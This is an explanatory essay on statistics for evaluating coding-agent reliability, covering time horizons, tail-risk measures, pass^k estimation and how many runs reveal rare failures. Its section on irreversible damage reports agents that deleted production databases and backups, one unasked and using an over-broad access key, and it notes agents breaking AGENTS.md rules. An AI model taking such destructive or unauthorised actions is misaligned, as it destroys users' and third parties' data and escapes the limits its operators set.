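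### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The measures so far depend on which tasks the evaluator included. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, instead reports how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to a chosen level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent's success rate is 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may itself take more or less than two hours.

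Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the estimate. Evaluators run each model about eight times on each task, time people on the same tasks, and then fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has a simple form if success is expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a task of length t, the odds are

(h / t)ᵇ

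where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b).

OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If b were 1, so that doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, the 80% horizon would be a quarter as long, or about 28 minutes, and the 99% horizon would be about one minute. If success fell more gradually, with b = 0.5, the 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, or about 7 minutes. These values of b are invented, but they show that two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons.

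METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers both levels, using more than a hundred software tasks. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. With the same two invented values of b, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of four hours or one hour. METR (2026) explains that its suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, which leaves little data for locating the point where they fail half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, so the suite is more likely to contain tasks near that length.

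A time horizon doesn't separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. An agent that always solves half of the two-hour tasks and never solves the rest has a 50% success rate at two hours, and so does an agent that solves every two-hour task on half of its attempts. Even at the 80% horizon, one run in five fails, and the horizon doesn't measure how serious those failures are.

### When failures differ in cost

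*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a typical pattern for agents, in which most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose that of 1,000 runs, 950 need no repair, 45 need one hour of repair each, and 5 need 200 hours each.

The success rate is 95%, and it would be the same if each of the 50 failures had taken a minute to repair. The mean loss is (45 × 1 + 5 × 200) / 1,000 = 1.045 hours per run. This is the right number for planning total repair time, but no run lost exactly that much time, and five runs account for 96% of the total. The mean would be nearly the same if every run had needed about an hour of repair.

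A quantile, or percentile, is the loss that a given share of runs doesn't exceed. When the 1,000 runs are sorted from smallest to largest loss, the 990th has a loss of one hour, so the 99th percentile is one hour. The size of the losses beyond that point doesn't affect the percentile.

Expected shortfall averages the losses beyond such a point. The worst 1% of these runs are ten runs, five at 200 hours and five at one hour, so their expected shortfall is (5 × 200 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 100.5 hours. The measure is designed to depend on the worst runs, but no run had a loss close to 100.5 hours, and ten runs at 100.5 hours each would give the same result. It also doesn't measure the other 99% of the runs.

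The next table shows how the measures respond when the losses change.

| 1,000 runs | Runs with a cost | Mean | 99th percentile | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 free, 45 at 1 hour, 5 at 200 hours | 5% | 1.045 hours | 1 hour | 100.5 hours |
| The five worst runs cost 2,000 hours each | 5% | 10.045 hours | 1 hour | 1,000.5 hours |
| The 950 free runs cost 1 hour each | 100% | 1.995 hours | 1 hour | 100.5 hours |
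| 950 free, 39 at 1 hour, 11 at 200 hours | 5% | 2.239 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |

In the second row, the damage is ten times worse, but the 99th percentile stays the same. In the third row, every run needs repair, yet the expected shortfall is unchanged. The last row shows how suddenly a percentile can change. With ten runs at 200 hours, the 99th percentile would still be one hour, and the eleventh raises it to 200 hours.

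The result also depends on the share of runs that counts as the tail. The expected shortfall of the worst 0.5% is 200 hours, because the five runs with smaller losses are excluded. If the boundary splits a group of equal losses, only the part inside the tail counts. On the date task, for example, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 2% that produce program E and half of the 6% that produce program D. Its expected shortfall is (0.02 × 400 + 0.03 × 8) / 0.05 = 164.8 hours.

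### The Princeton reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combine many of these ideas in twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Neither set of tasks tests software development, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

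| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use a similar mix of actions, take them in a similar order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
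| Safety | How often the agent follows the rules, and how severe its violations are |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. With five runs, it is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. If p̂ equalled the true success probability for each task, generator A would score 0.64 and generator B would score 1. A generator that fails every run of every task would also score 1, because the measure is designed to exclude capability.

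Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows this effect. An agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy has only 0.55. The tracker also explains an error in the preprint's formula, which gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, whether one run in five failed or three did. The final version of the paper corrects it.

According to the corrected results, accuracy improved greatly over two years of new models, but reliability improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

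The newer models gave more realistic confidence levels, but were not reliably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. They handled failing tools well, but some still had trouble when the instructions were reworded.

Part of the slow progress comes from how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. Robustness makes up a third of the score and is already at least 0.84 for every agent, so it has little room to improve. The team also acknowledges that its choice of measures is subjective and that it tested only one harness per benchmark.

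The recent models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score, but their safety score is an average, so it can still be high despite rare disasters. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the mean severity of the violations. One agent in the tracker broke a rule in 6% of its tasks, with a mean severity of 0.53, and scored 0.97 for safety. An agent that broke rules half as often, but always with the highest severity of 1, would receive the same score.

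The severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 compress the differences further. Suppose an evaluator grades the 45 one-hour failures in the repair example as low severity and the five 200-hour failures as high. A 200-fold difference in repair time then counts as a fourfold one, and the safety score is 1 − (0.045 × 0.25 + 0.005 × 1), or about 0.98. The score would be the same if each of the five worst failures took 2,000 hours to repair.

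## When rare failures should outweigh the average

People who want to judge code generators by their worst results usually cite the number of runs, the length of the jobs and irreversible damage. A well-constructed average accounts for some of these concerns, but it works badly when a loss is permanent, falls on outsiders or coincides with many others.

### Many runs

If each run fails with probability ε, then n runs produce about nε failures. With ε = 0.001, a developer who starts ten runs a day sees a failure about once every 100 days, while a company that starts 100,000 runs a day sees about 100 failures every day.

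In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a common failure in which an agent breaks a clear, strict rule in its AGENTS.md file. He roughly estimates that this happens once per 100 rule-agent-days, where a rule-agent-day is one agent working for one day under one rule. At that rate, ten agents under ten rules break a rule about once a day, and a thousand agents under the same ten rules do so about a hundred times a day.

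Luu considers the smaller number acceptable if the failures aren't catastrophic and a person usually catches them in review. He thinks the same rate doesn't work at all with hundreds or thousands of agents. It also doesn't work with only a few agents if nobody reviews the code and a failure can cause serious problems.

The larger operation is worse off even though the number of violations per agent is the same. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to notice and repair each violation. Ten agents causing one violation a day require 15 minutes of review, but a thousand agents causing a hundred a day require 25 hours, and the reviewers have to find those violations among the work of all thousand agents. A company could hire reviewers in proportion, but it would lose much of the benefit of running so many agents. If it doesn't, more violations reach users. If one violation in a thousand is serious,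 ten agents cause a serious one about every three years, while a thousand agents cause one every ten days.

### Long jobs

When every step of a long job must succeed, even a small error rate per step makes the whole job likely to fail. If each of m steps succeeds independently with probability 1 − ε, the job succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. At 99% per step, a 50-step job succeeds 61% of the time and a 200-step job succeeds 13% of the time. To complete 200 steps 95% of the time, an agent can fail on only about one step in 3,900.

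In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success changes with task length. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to complete them. Their partial-credit score is the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed correctly.

| Time a person needs | Pass@1, all tasks | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, document processing |
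|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Software tasks show the steepest decline, while document processing barely changes. One reason is that a document task may need only four to eight tool calls even when it takes a person most of an hour. These averages mix strong and weak models. On software tasks longer than half an hour, the four best models solved 75% to 82%, and the weakest solved 0.5%. All ten models are now old. The harness stopped runs that used too many steps or tokens, which may explain some of the failures on long tasks.

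Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to scores on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B solved 75.8% and 74.7% of the shortest tasks, but 34.3% and 54.5% of the longest.

Khanal and colleagues' own numbers mostly contradict their further claim that success falls faster than it would if each step failed independently. They assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones, so if steps failed independently, a model that solves a share p of the shortest tasks would solve p⁴ of the longer ones. Eight of the ten models did better than this, including Mistral Small 3.2, which solved 63% against a predicted 30%. Qwen3 30B did worse, solving 22% against a predicted 33%. The slower decline in most models doesn't show that errors are independent, because an agent can correct some of its mistakes, and an average over easy and hard tasks falls more slowly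 than the formula predicts.

Their advice to split long tasks into short ones also needs a correction. They estimate that splitting could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on the longest tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But if a job has three short parts that each succeed 92.9% of the time, all three succeed only 80% of the time, so splitting alone gains almost nothing. Splitting helps if each part is checked, and retried if it fails, before the next one starts. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each part succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole job 98.5%.

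### Damage that nobody can undo

Retries don't help if the first attempt destroys something. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how this nearly happened to him in February 2026. He had asked a coding agent to remove duplicate resources it had created while moving a website. The agent deleted the live system behind an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups disappeared with it.

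Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Without that copy, he writes, the older courses would have lost their data permanently. He blames himself for letting the agent run destructive commands. He had also ignored its advice to keep the two projects separate, because combining them saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports a similar event at PocketOS, his car rental software company. An agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, though nobody had told it to. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the hosting company. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found and used an access key with far broader permissions than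 the work required.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since recovered all of the data. In both cases, a loss that seemed permanent turned out to be only an outage because the hosting company had a copy that the customer couldn't see.

Neither case can be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended well. But both show how much the severity of a failure depends on the setup. A customer who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while the route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route, so customers can now reverse the deletion even if agents still make the same mistake just as often.

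### Defect rate and who can use an agent

On brooker.co.za, Brooker predicts that defect rate will limit how widely agents are used more than capability will. If defects are frequent and serious, almost nobody can use the agent. Frequent but minor defects are acceptable in one-off scripts and small experiments. If defects are rare but serious, only experts can use the agent safely, because debugging its code often takes more understanding than writing it did. An agent becomes useful to everybody only when its defects are rare and minor.

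He offers this as a hypothesis, without data on who uses agents or why people stop using them, and he works for a company that sells tools for making agents more correct. Defects and capability are also not fully separate, because a more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes on the same task. His claim is more plausible if read as saying that investing in an agent's worst results would attract more users than investing in its best ones. In Princeton University's tracker, progress on reliability is slow mainly because of open-ended tasks, where even the latest models barely improved.

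Brooker also wants benchmarks to record how serious each failure is. That request is easier to defend than the prediction, and it doesn't require abandoning averages.

### What a full average includes

Suppose agent X fails on 5% of its runs, and each failure takes an hour to repair. Agent Y has a one-hour failure on 1% of its runs, and on one run in 10,000 it destroys something that takes 2,000 hours to rebuild. Y has the better success rate, 98.99% against 95%. But X loses an average of 0.05 hours per run and Y loses 0.21, so X is better when measured by mean hours lost. The mistake in pass/fail scoring is to treat all failures as equal, and averaging the full losses avoids it.

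The argument from volume also becomes weaker once the average includes severity. A company that makes a thousand times as many runs has a thousand times the losses and the benefits, so an agent that was worth using before still is. More runs also make the average a better guide, provided that failures are independent, because the standard deviation of the number of failures is only about the square root of the expected number, √(nε). A team that expects one failure may easily get none or three, while a company that expects 10,000 will usually be within 2% of that number.

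The weak point is the phrase "in full". If a team's record happens to contain no disaster, the team will calculate Y's mean loss as 0.01 hours, and Y will appear to be five times better than X. Brooker illustrates agents' outcomes with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Real losses do have a mean, because they can't exceed the value of everything the agent can reach, but most of that mean may come from events the team has never seen.

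### The trouble with a strict worst-case rule

The opposite approach, which decision theorists call maximin, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. This rule is almost useless for comparing code generators because nearly all of them could produce a disastrous program.

In the date example, maximin rates the instructions with and without the extra sentence as equally bad, although that sentence made program E ten times rarer. Someone following maximin would also accept a certain loss of 399 hours to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 400. Maximin can't justify going back to human programmers either, because they also delete databases occasionally.

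Worst-case reasoning works much better when a team applies it to permissions, because the team can work out the most an agent could destroy by reading its access settings, without estimating how often it makes mistakes. Grigorev reorganised his system on this basis. His agents no longer execute infrastructure commands, he reviews every plan himself, and he keeps backups that the same command can't delete. Every night, software restores a backup and checks that the data is readable. He gave up some speed, but another mistake by an agent should do far less damage.

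### Cheap checks and reversible errors

Much agent work carries no risk of disaster, and a high failure rate can be acceptable there. Luu imagines an agent that solves an open mathematical problem once in 100 attempts and returns gibberish the other 99 times. That would be an excellent result for a mathematician who can recognise and discard the gibberish. An agent that wrote one reasonable code review in 100 would be worthless, because the reader would have to redo every review to find the good one.

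Luu has also used this approach for data analysis, letting an agent revise its own work in a loop. Whenever he looked at a part he hadn't already corrected, it was wrong. Even so, he got an acceptable analysis with about five minutes of work spread over a few days, and he guesses that doing it by hand would have taken two days.

These savings depend on whether the person checking the output can spot its errors. Luu came across another agent's analysis that attributed 514% of a system's resources to a single task. An expert who notices that this is impossible loses a few seconds, but a beginner who misses it may buy the wrong equipment, even though both face the same error rate.

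Most code edits are also easy to reverse before release, since developers keep earlier versions. For this kind of work, a team can compare agents by their average success rate and average cost, because a rare failure that somebody would catch and undo in a minute is hardly worth paying extra to prevent.

### Where the average falls short

Permanent losses are harder to average because they can end the series of runs. Suppose each run saves a small company one hour of work but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the company, which is worth 5,000 hours. The company gains half an hour per run on average, but if it plans 10,000 runs, it has a 63% chance of being destroyed before it finishes them. An investor with shares in a thousand such companies would get close to the average result, but someone who owns only one would probably lose it.

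Defenders of averages can correctly argue that 5,000 hours understates the loss from closing the company. If that loss is set above 10,000 hours, the mean becomes negative and averaging leads to the cautious choice. But the decision then depends almost entirely on a number that somebody has to choose.

Estimates of the harm from a failure often leave out losses to third parties. According to Crane, some PocketOS customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", so an outage at PocketOS also stops work at car rental firms that never used the agent. A software company that counts only its own repair hours would leave out those firms' losses.

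Complaint counts also understate how many people a failure affects. Luu compared support tickets with the number of people affected by major incidents at his company and typically found about 200 affected users per ticket. By that ratio, an incident with six tickets affected about 1,200 people. He calls this a quick order-of-magnitude estimate and suspects the ratio is higher for less severe bugs.

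Even when a total counts everyone's gains and losses, the way they are distributed may be unfair. If an agent saves a software company 1,000 hours and makes the company's customers lose 900, the total is positive, but the customers got none of the benefit and may not have agreed to the risk.

Correlated failures can make the worst day far worse without changing the mean. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of wrongly deleting a system. If the failures are independent, the company loses about one system a day and almost never more than five. If every agent follows the same faulty instruction, the company might lose nothing for 999 days and then lose 1,000 systems at once. The mean is one system a day in both cases. A support team that can restore ten systems a day would easily keep up with the independent failures but would need 100 days to recover from the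 shared one.

Correlated failures can also defeat safeguards. If a database and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss, and the losses are independent, both will be lost in one case in a million. When one command can delete both, as in Grigorev's case, the chance of losing both may be close to 1 in 1,000, and the backup provides very little protection against that command.

### Which criterion fits

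A team can limit the probability of a serious failure, which is less extreme than maximin but stricter than using the mean. The limit for each run depends on the number of runs. If a company makes n runs a year and accepts a probability r of at least one serious failure in that year, each run can have a failure probability of at most about r/n. For 100,000 runs and an accepted risk of 1% a year, that is one in ten million per run. Expected shortfall is useful when the size of losses matters as well as their frequency.

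The table matches each criterion to the conditions that suit it.

| Criterion | Number of runs | Reversibility | Quality of checking | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | Any number, if failures cost about the same | Easy to undo | Cheap and reliable | The person using the agent |
| Mean loss | Many, with mostly independent failures | Repairable at a known cost | Misses some errors, but the team learns of them later | An organization that can afford it |
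| Limit on serious failures, or expected shortfall | Enough to make a serious failure likely, or any number if failures cluster | Slow or expensive to repair | Misses some serious errors | Customers who have accepted a stated risk |
| Hard constraint on what the agent can do | Any number | Permanent | Too late to stop the damage | Outsiders, or a company that wouldn't survive |

A team may need several of these criteria to evaluate one agent, because the agent's actions differ in what they can damage. The team might compare agents by success rate on draft code and by mean loss on released code, and let none of them delete customer data.

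## How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a coding agent deletes files the user needs in one run out of 1,000. If a team tests the agent 100 times, it has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing this failure. An agent that never deletes needed files would also show no failures, so 100 runs do little to tell the two agents apart.

### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability ε, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on ε, set this probability to 5%:

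(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly −ε, so

ε ≈ 3 / n

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.3% after 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%.

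The 95% is a property of the test, not the agent. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most about 5% of such tests will show no failures.

Many good agents also fail the test. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs satisfies the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance is 74%. A team can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it then needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

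In Luu's caveman test, described in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the 50 standard runs cost an average of $24.21 and took almost 17 minutes each. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $72,600 and take 35 days if run one after another. Luu used a high reasoning setting, so many teams would pay less. With a single-prompt generator that costs one cent per program, 3,000 runs would cost $30.

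Rejecting a bad agent is much cheaper, because the team can stop at the first failure. If one run in 100 fails, the first failure takes 100 runs to find on average, or about $2,400. But supporting a claim that is ten times stricter costs ten times as much. In the earlier example, a company with 100,000 runs a year set a limit of one serious failure in ten million runs. Supporting that limit by testing alone would take 30 million clean runs, or about $726 million at Luu's price.

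### Confidence intervals near zero

The usual textbook interval for a failure rate is

q̂ ± 1.96 × √(q̂(1 − q̂) / n)

where q̂ is the observed share of failures. After a clean record, q̂ is 0 and the interval has no width, even if the team made only three runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that an estimated standard error of zero doesn't establish that the true probability is exactly 0 or 1. One failure in 1,000 runs gives an interval from −0.1% to 0.3%, and a negative failure rate is impossible.

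The exact binomial interval avoids both problems. Its upper limit is the rate at which so few failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which so many would. For one failure in 1,000 runs, it extends from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. (After a clean record, this two-sided interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n, slightly above the one-sided 3/n.)

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the team has seen. With one failure, the upper confidence limit is about 200 times the lower one. With ten, it is about four times the lower one, but seeing ten failures takes about 10,000 runs if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

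Three runs per task, a common number in agent evaluations, give very little information about any single task. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 of 100 tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three, and had mixed results on seven. It calls the outcomes on the first 93 deterministic. But three passes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence (this is the exact bound, since the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs). The results are stronger evidence about the whole set, because far more than seven tasks would have had mixed results if many of the 93 had success probabilities near one half.

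### Why the worst of 10 differs from the worst of 100

The worst observed result tends to get worse with more runs, so it is an unreliable way to compare generators. With the repair times given earlier for the date function, going from 10 to 100 runs raises the median worst loss from 8 to 400 hours and the average worst loss from 77 to 348 hours.

A team that compared the worst loss in 10 runs of one setup with the worst loss in 100 runs of an identical setup would probably conclude that the second was far more dangerous. A fair comparison uses equal numbers of runs. If the team already has the 100 runs, it can find the worst loss in every possible group of ten and average the results.

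### Mistakes in estimating pass^k

One mistake with pass^k, the chance that all k runs on a task succeed, is to estimate it for a k larger than the number of runs per task. The unbiased estimator doesn't work in that case. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note the same limit for pass@k in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

No formula can remove this limit. With m runs on a task, the average value of any estimate based on the number of successes is a polynomial in p of degree at most m. The target, pᵏ, has degree k, so no such estimate can match it on average for every p when m is less than k. For example, an agent that succeeds in five out of five runs could have p = 0.99, which makes its pass^100 about 37%, or p = 0.80, which makes it practically zero.

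Another mistake is to raise a task's observed success rate to the power k, as the online explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* recommends. The earlier pass^2 example had the same upward bias, which can more than triple an estimate of pass^5. If the true success rate is 0.5, pass^5 is 3.1%, but the shortcut gives 11% on average from five runs, because lucky samples raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the shortcut is equivalent to drawing k results from the observed runs with replacement, so it can count one success several times.

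Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power k usually errs in the opposite direction, as with GPT-4o's customer-service results. The error can be large even for k = 3. Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated pass^3 of 65% on the data-processing tasks, because it passed that share of them in all three runs. Its average success rate was between 67% and 70%, depending on how many of the seven tasks with mixed results passed once and how many passed twice. The cube of that rate is 31% to 34%.

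The error from estimating pass^k by raising pass@1 to the power k grows with k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%, but the estimate, 0.665²⁰, is only about 0.03%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same inequality for runs that share a hidden condition, and proposes using the gap between pass^k and the average raised to the power k as a warning that runs aren't independent. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability 0.9 when a server is idle and 0.5 when it's busy, and each condition holds for half of the test sessions. Its average success rate is 0.7, so five independent runs would all succeed 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but five runs in the same session all succeed 31% of the time.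 This diagnostic works only within a task, because a large gap across a whole benchmark may just mean that some tasks are harder than others.

### More runs or more tasks

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating tasks and adding new ones. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the average success rate as

τ² / M + w / (MN)

where τ² is the variance of p between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p). The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from randomness between runs. More runs per task reduce only the second term.

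The next table applies the formula to 400 runs, with task success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

For estimating performance on new tasks, 20 runs on each of 20 tasks give about as much information as single runs on 55 different tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. In a simulation with this layout, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a standard error of 0.073 with the correct method and 0.025 when they treated the results as independent.

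Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a team runs each of 30 tasks 100 times and sees no failures. The upper bound on the average failure rate for those 30 tasks is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But if failures depend mostly on the task, with some tasks failing nearly every time and others almost never, the team effectively has only 30 independent results, and the bound for new tasks is about 10%.

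Miscounting can happen within a single run too. *Beyond pass@k* describes an evaluation formula that counts unit tests as if they were runs. Two submissions, each run once, passed 40% of their tests, but the one that passed 4 of 10 got a pass@5 of 0.976 and the one that passed 2 of 5 got 1.0.

Luu found that on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the best models pass most tasks in either all four runs or none. A small group of tasks therefore determines the ranking, and he argues that replacing a few of the roughly 100 tasks could move Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5. Extra runs on the same tasks wouldn't reveal how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

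For estimating the average success rate, the best allocation gives each task a number of runs proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's success rate. If one task has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.99, the best split of 12 runs is ten and two, which lowers the standard error by about 17% compared with six each. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, estimated each task's variance from 16 responses from each of four models and found that allocating runs this way reduced the spread of the overall score at every budget.

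This allocation is poor for finding rare failures because it gives the task with p = 0.99 only two runs. Kazdan and colleagues show that for pass@k with large k, a team should concentrate its runs on the hardest tasks. Swapping success and failure in their formula shows that for pass^k, the team should instead concentrate on tasks that almost always succeed, with the most runs where p is about 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.95 for pass^10.

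### Pooling information across tasks

A team with only a few runs per task can sometimes learn more by fitting one model to all of them. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the task success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The chance of s successes in b runs on a randomly chosen task is then

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

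where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that computers can evaluate. Software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and the fitted curve then gives an estimate for any k. Kazdan and colleagues use this beta-binomial model for pass@k. When they compared its predictions with results from 10,000 samples per problem, it was more accurate than earlier methods.

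The same curve gives pass^k as B(α + k, β) / B(α, β). With α = 9 and β = 1, the average success probability is 0.9 and pass^k simplifies to 9 / (9 + k). So pass^10 is 47% and pass^100 is 8.3%.

The second estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Another possibility is that 27% of tasks always succeed, 64% succeed with probability 0.89, and the rest succeed with probability 0.65. With four runs per task, this mixture produces the same proportions of tasks with zero, one, two, three and four successes as the beta curve, apart from rounding, but its pass^100 is 27%. Adding more tasks with four runs each would never show whether the mixture or the beta curve is right.

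The model also assumes that runs on a task are independent and that the tasks resemble independent draws from one population. A single beta curve may poorly fit a benchmark that mixes routine edits with research problems.

### Power analysis

A team that compares two setups needs enough runs to detect a difference between them. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating this number in advance. For each agent, the number of complete passes through the benchmark should be at least

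n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ), z₂ is 0.84.

In their data, the median σ was 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Each pass covers 500 tasks, so 9 passes for each of two agents come to 9,000 runs.

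This is sensible advice for comparing agents on a fixed benchmark. But σ measures variation between passes through the same 500 tasks, so the calculation doesn't show how the agents would compare on other tasks. It also treats σ as known. A team can't estimate σ from one or two passes, so the smallest recommended numbers are too optimistic.

Rare failures require far larger samples. By a similar formula for failure rates, detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 runs per setup. At $24.21 a run, comparing two setups would cost about $2.3 million.

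Even a large improvement can take many runs to confirm. In the earlier example, a new rule that cut failures from 5% to 1% broke even after 150 runs, but detecting that improvement with 80% power takes roughly 280 runs with the rule and 280 without it. If the rule is easy to add and its possible side effects are minor, a team may do better to adopt it on engineering judgement and keep counting failures during normal use.

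### Testing for consistency

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of whether an agent behaves the same way when its instructions are reworded or irrelevant details of its environment change.

The first test compares the agent's outputs for each task's original prompt and several altered versions of it. Software scores the similarity of every pair of outputs from 0 to 1. The test averages the scores within each task and then over M tasks. If the average is Ū and the standard deviation between tasks is σ̂, the test statistic is √M × (Ū − 1) / σ̂. If this is strongly negative, we conclude that the agent isn't perfectly consistent.

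Perfect consistency is an awkward hypothesis to test in this way. If it's true, every pair scores exactly 1, so σ̂ is 0 and the statistic becomes 0/0. A single pair scoring below 1 disproves it without a statistical test. It would be more useful to test whether consistency exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.99. The theory also assumes that every task has the same expected consistency, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences between tasks described above.

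The second test compares sequences of actions, such as tool calls. It checks whether sequences from the original prompt resemble one another more than they resemble sequences from reworded prompts. It suits coding agents better because it allows for ordinary variation between runs and detects only a change in the distribution. A positive result shows that the rewording changed the agent's methods, but the new methods may work just as well.

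### Stopping early and choosing what to count

The calculations so far assume that the team sets the number of runs before it sees the results. Suppose a team instead restarts its count after every failure, without changing the agent, until it gets 3,000 clean runs in a row. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will reach this goal after about 19,000 runs on average, with about 19 failures along the way. If the team reports only the final 3,000, it will claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even though the full set of runs shows a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

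Ending tests early on tasks that look settled can also hide failures. Suppose p is 0.9 and the team runs each task twice, then adds eight more runs only if the first two disagree. The observed failure rate averages 4.2% instead of the true 10%, because most tasks stop after two successes. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) avoids this bias by running every task in both a pilot stage and a second stage, with the weight of each stage fixed in advance. The pilot results can then determine how many more runs each task gets without biasing the average.

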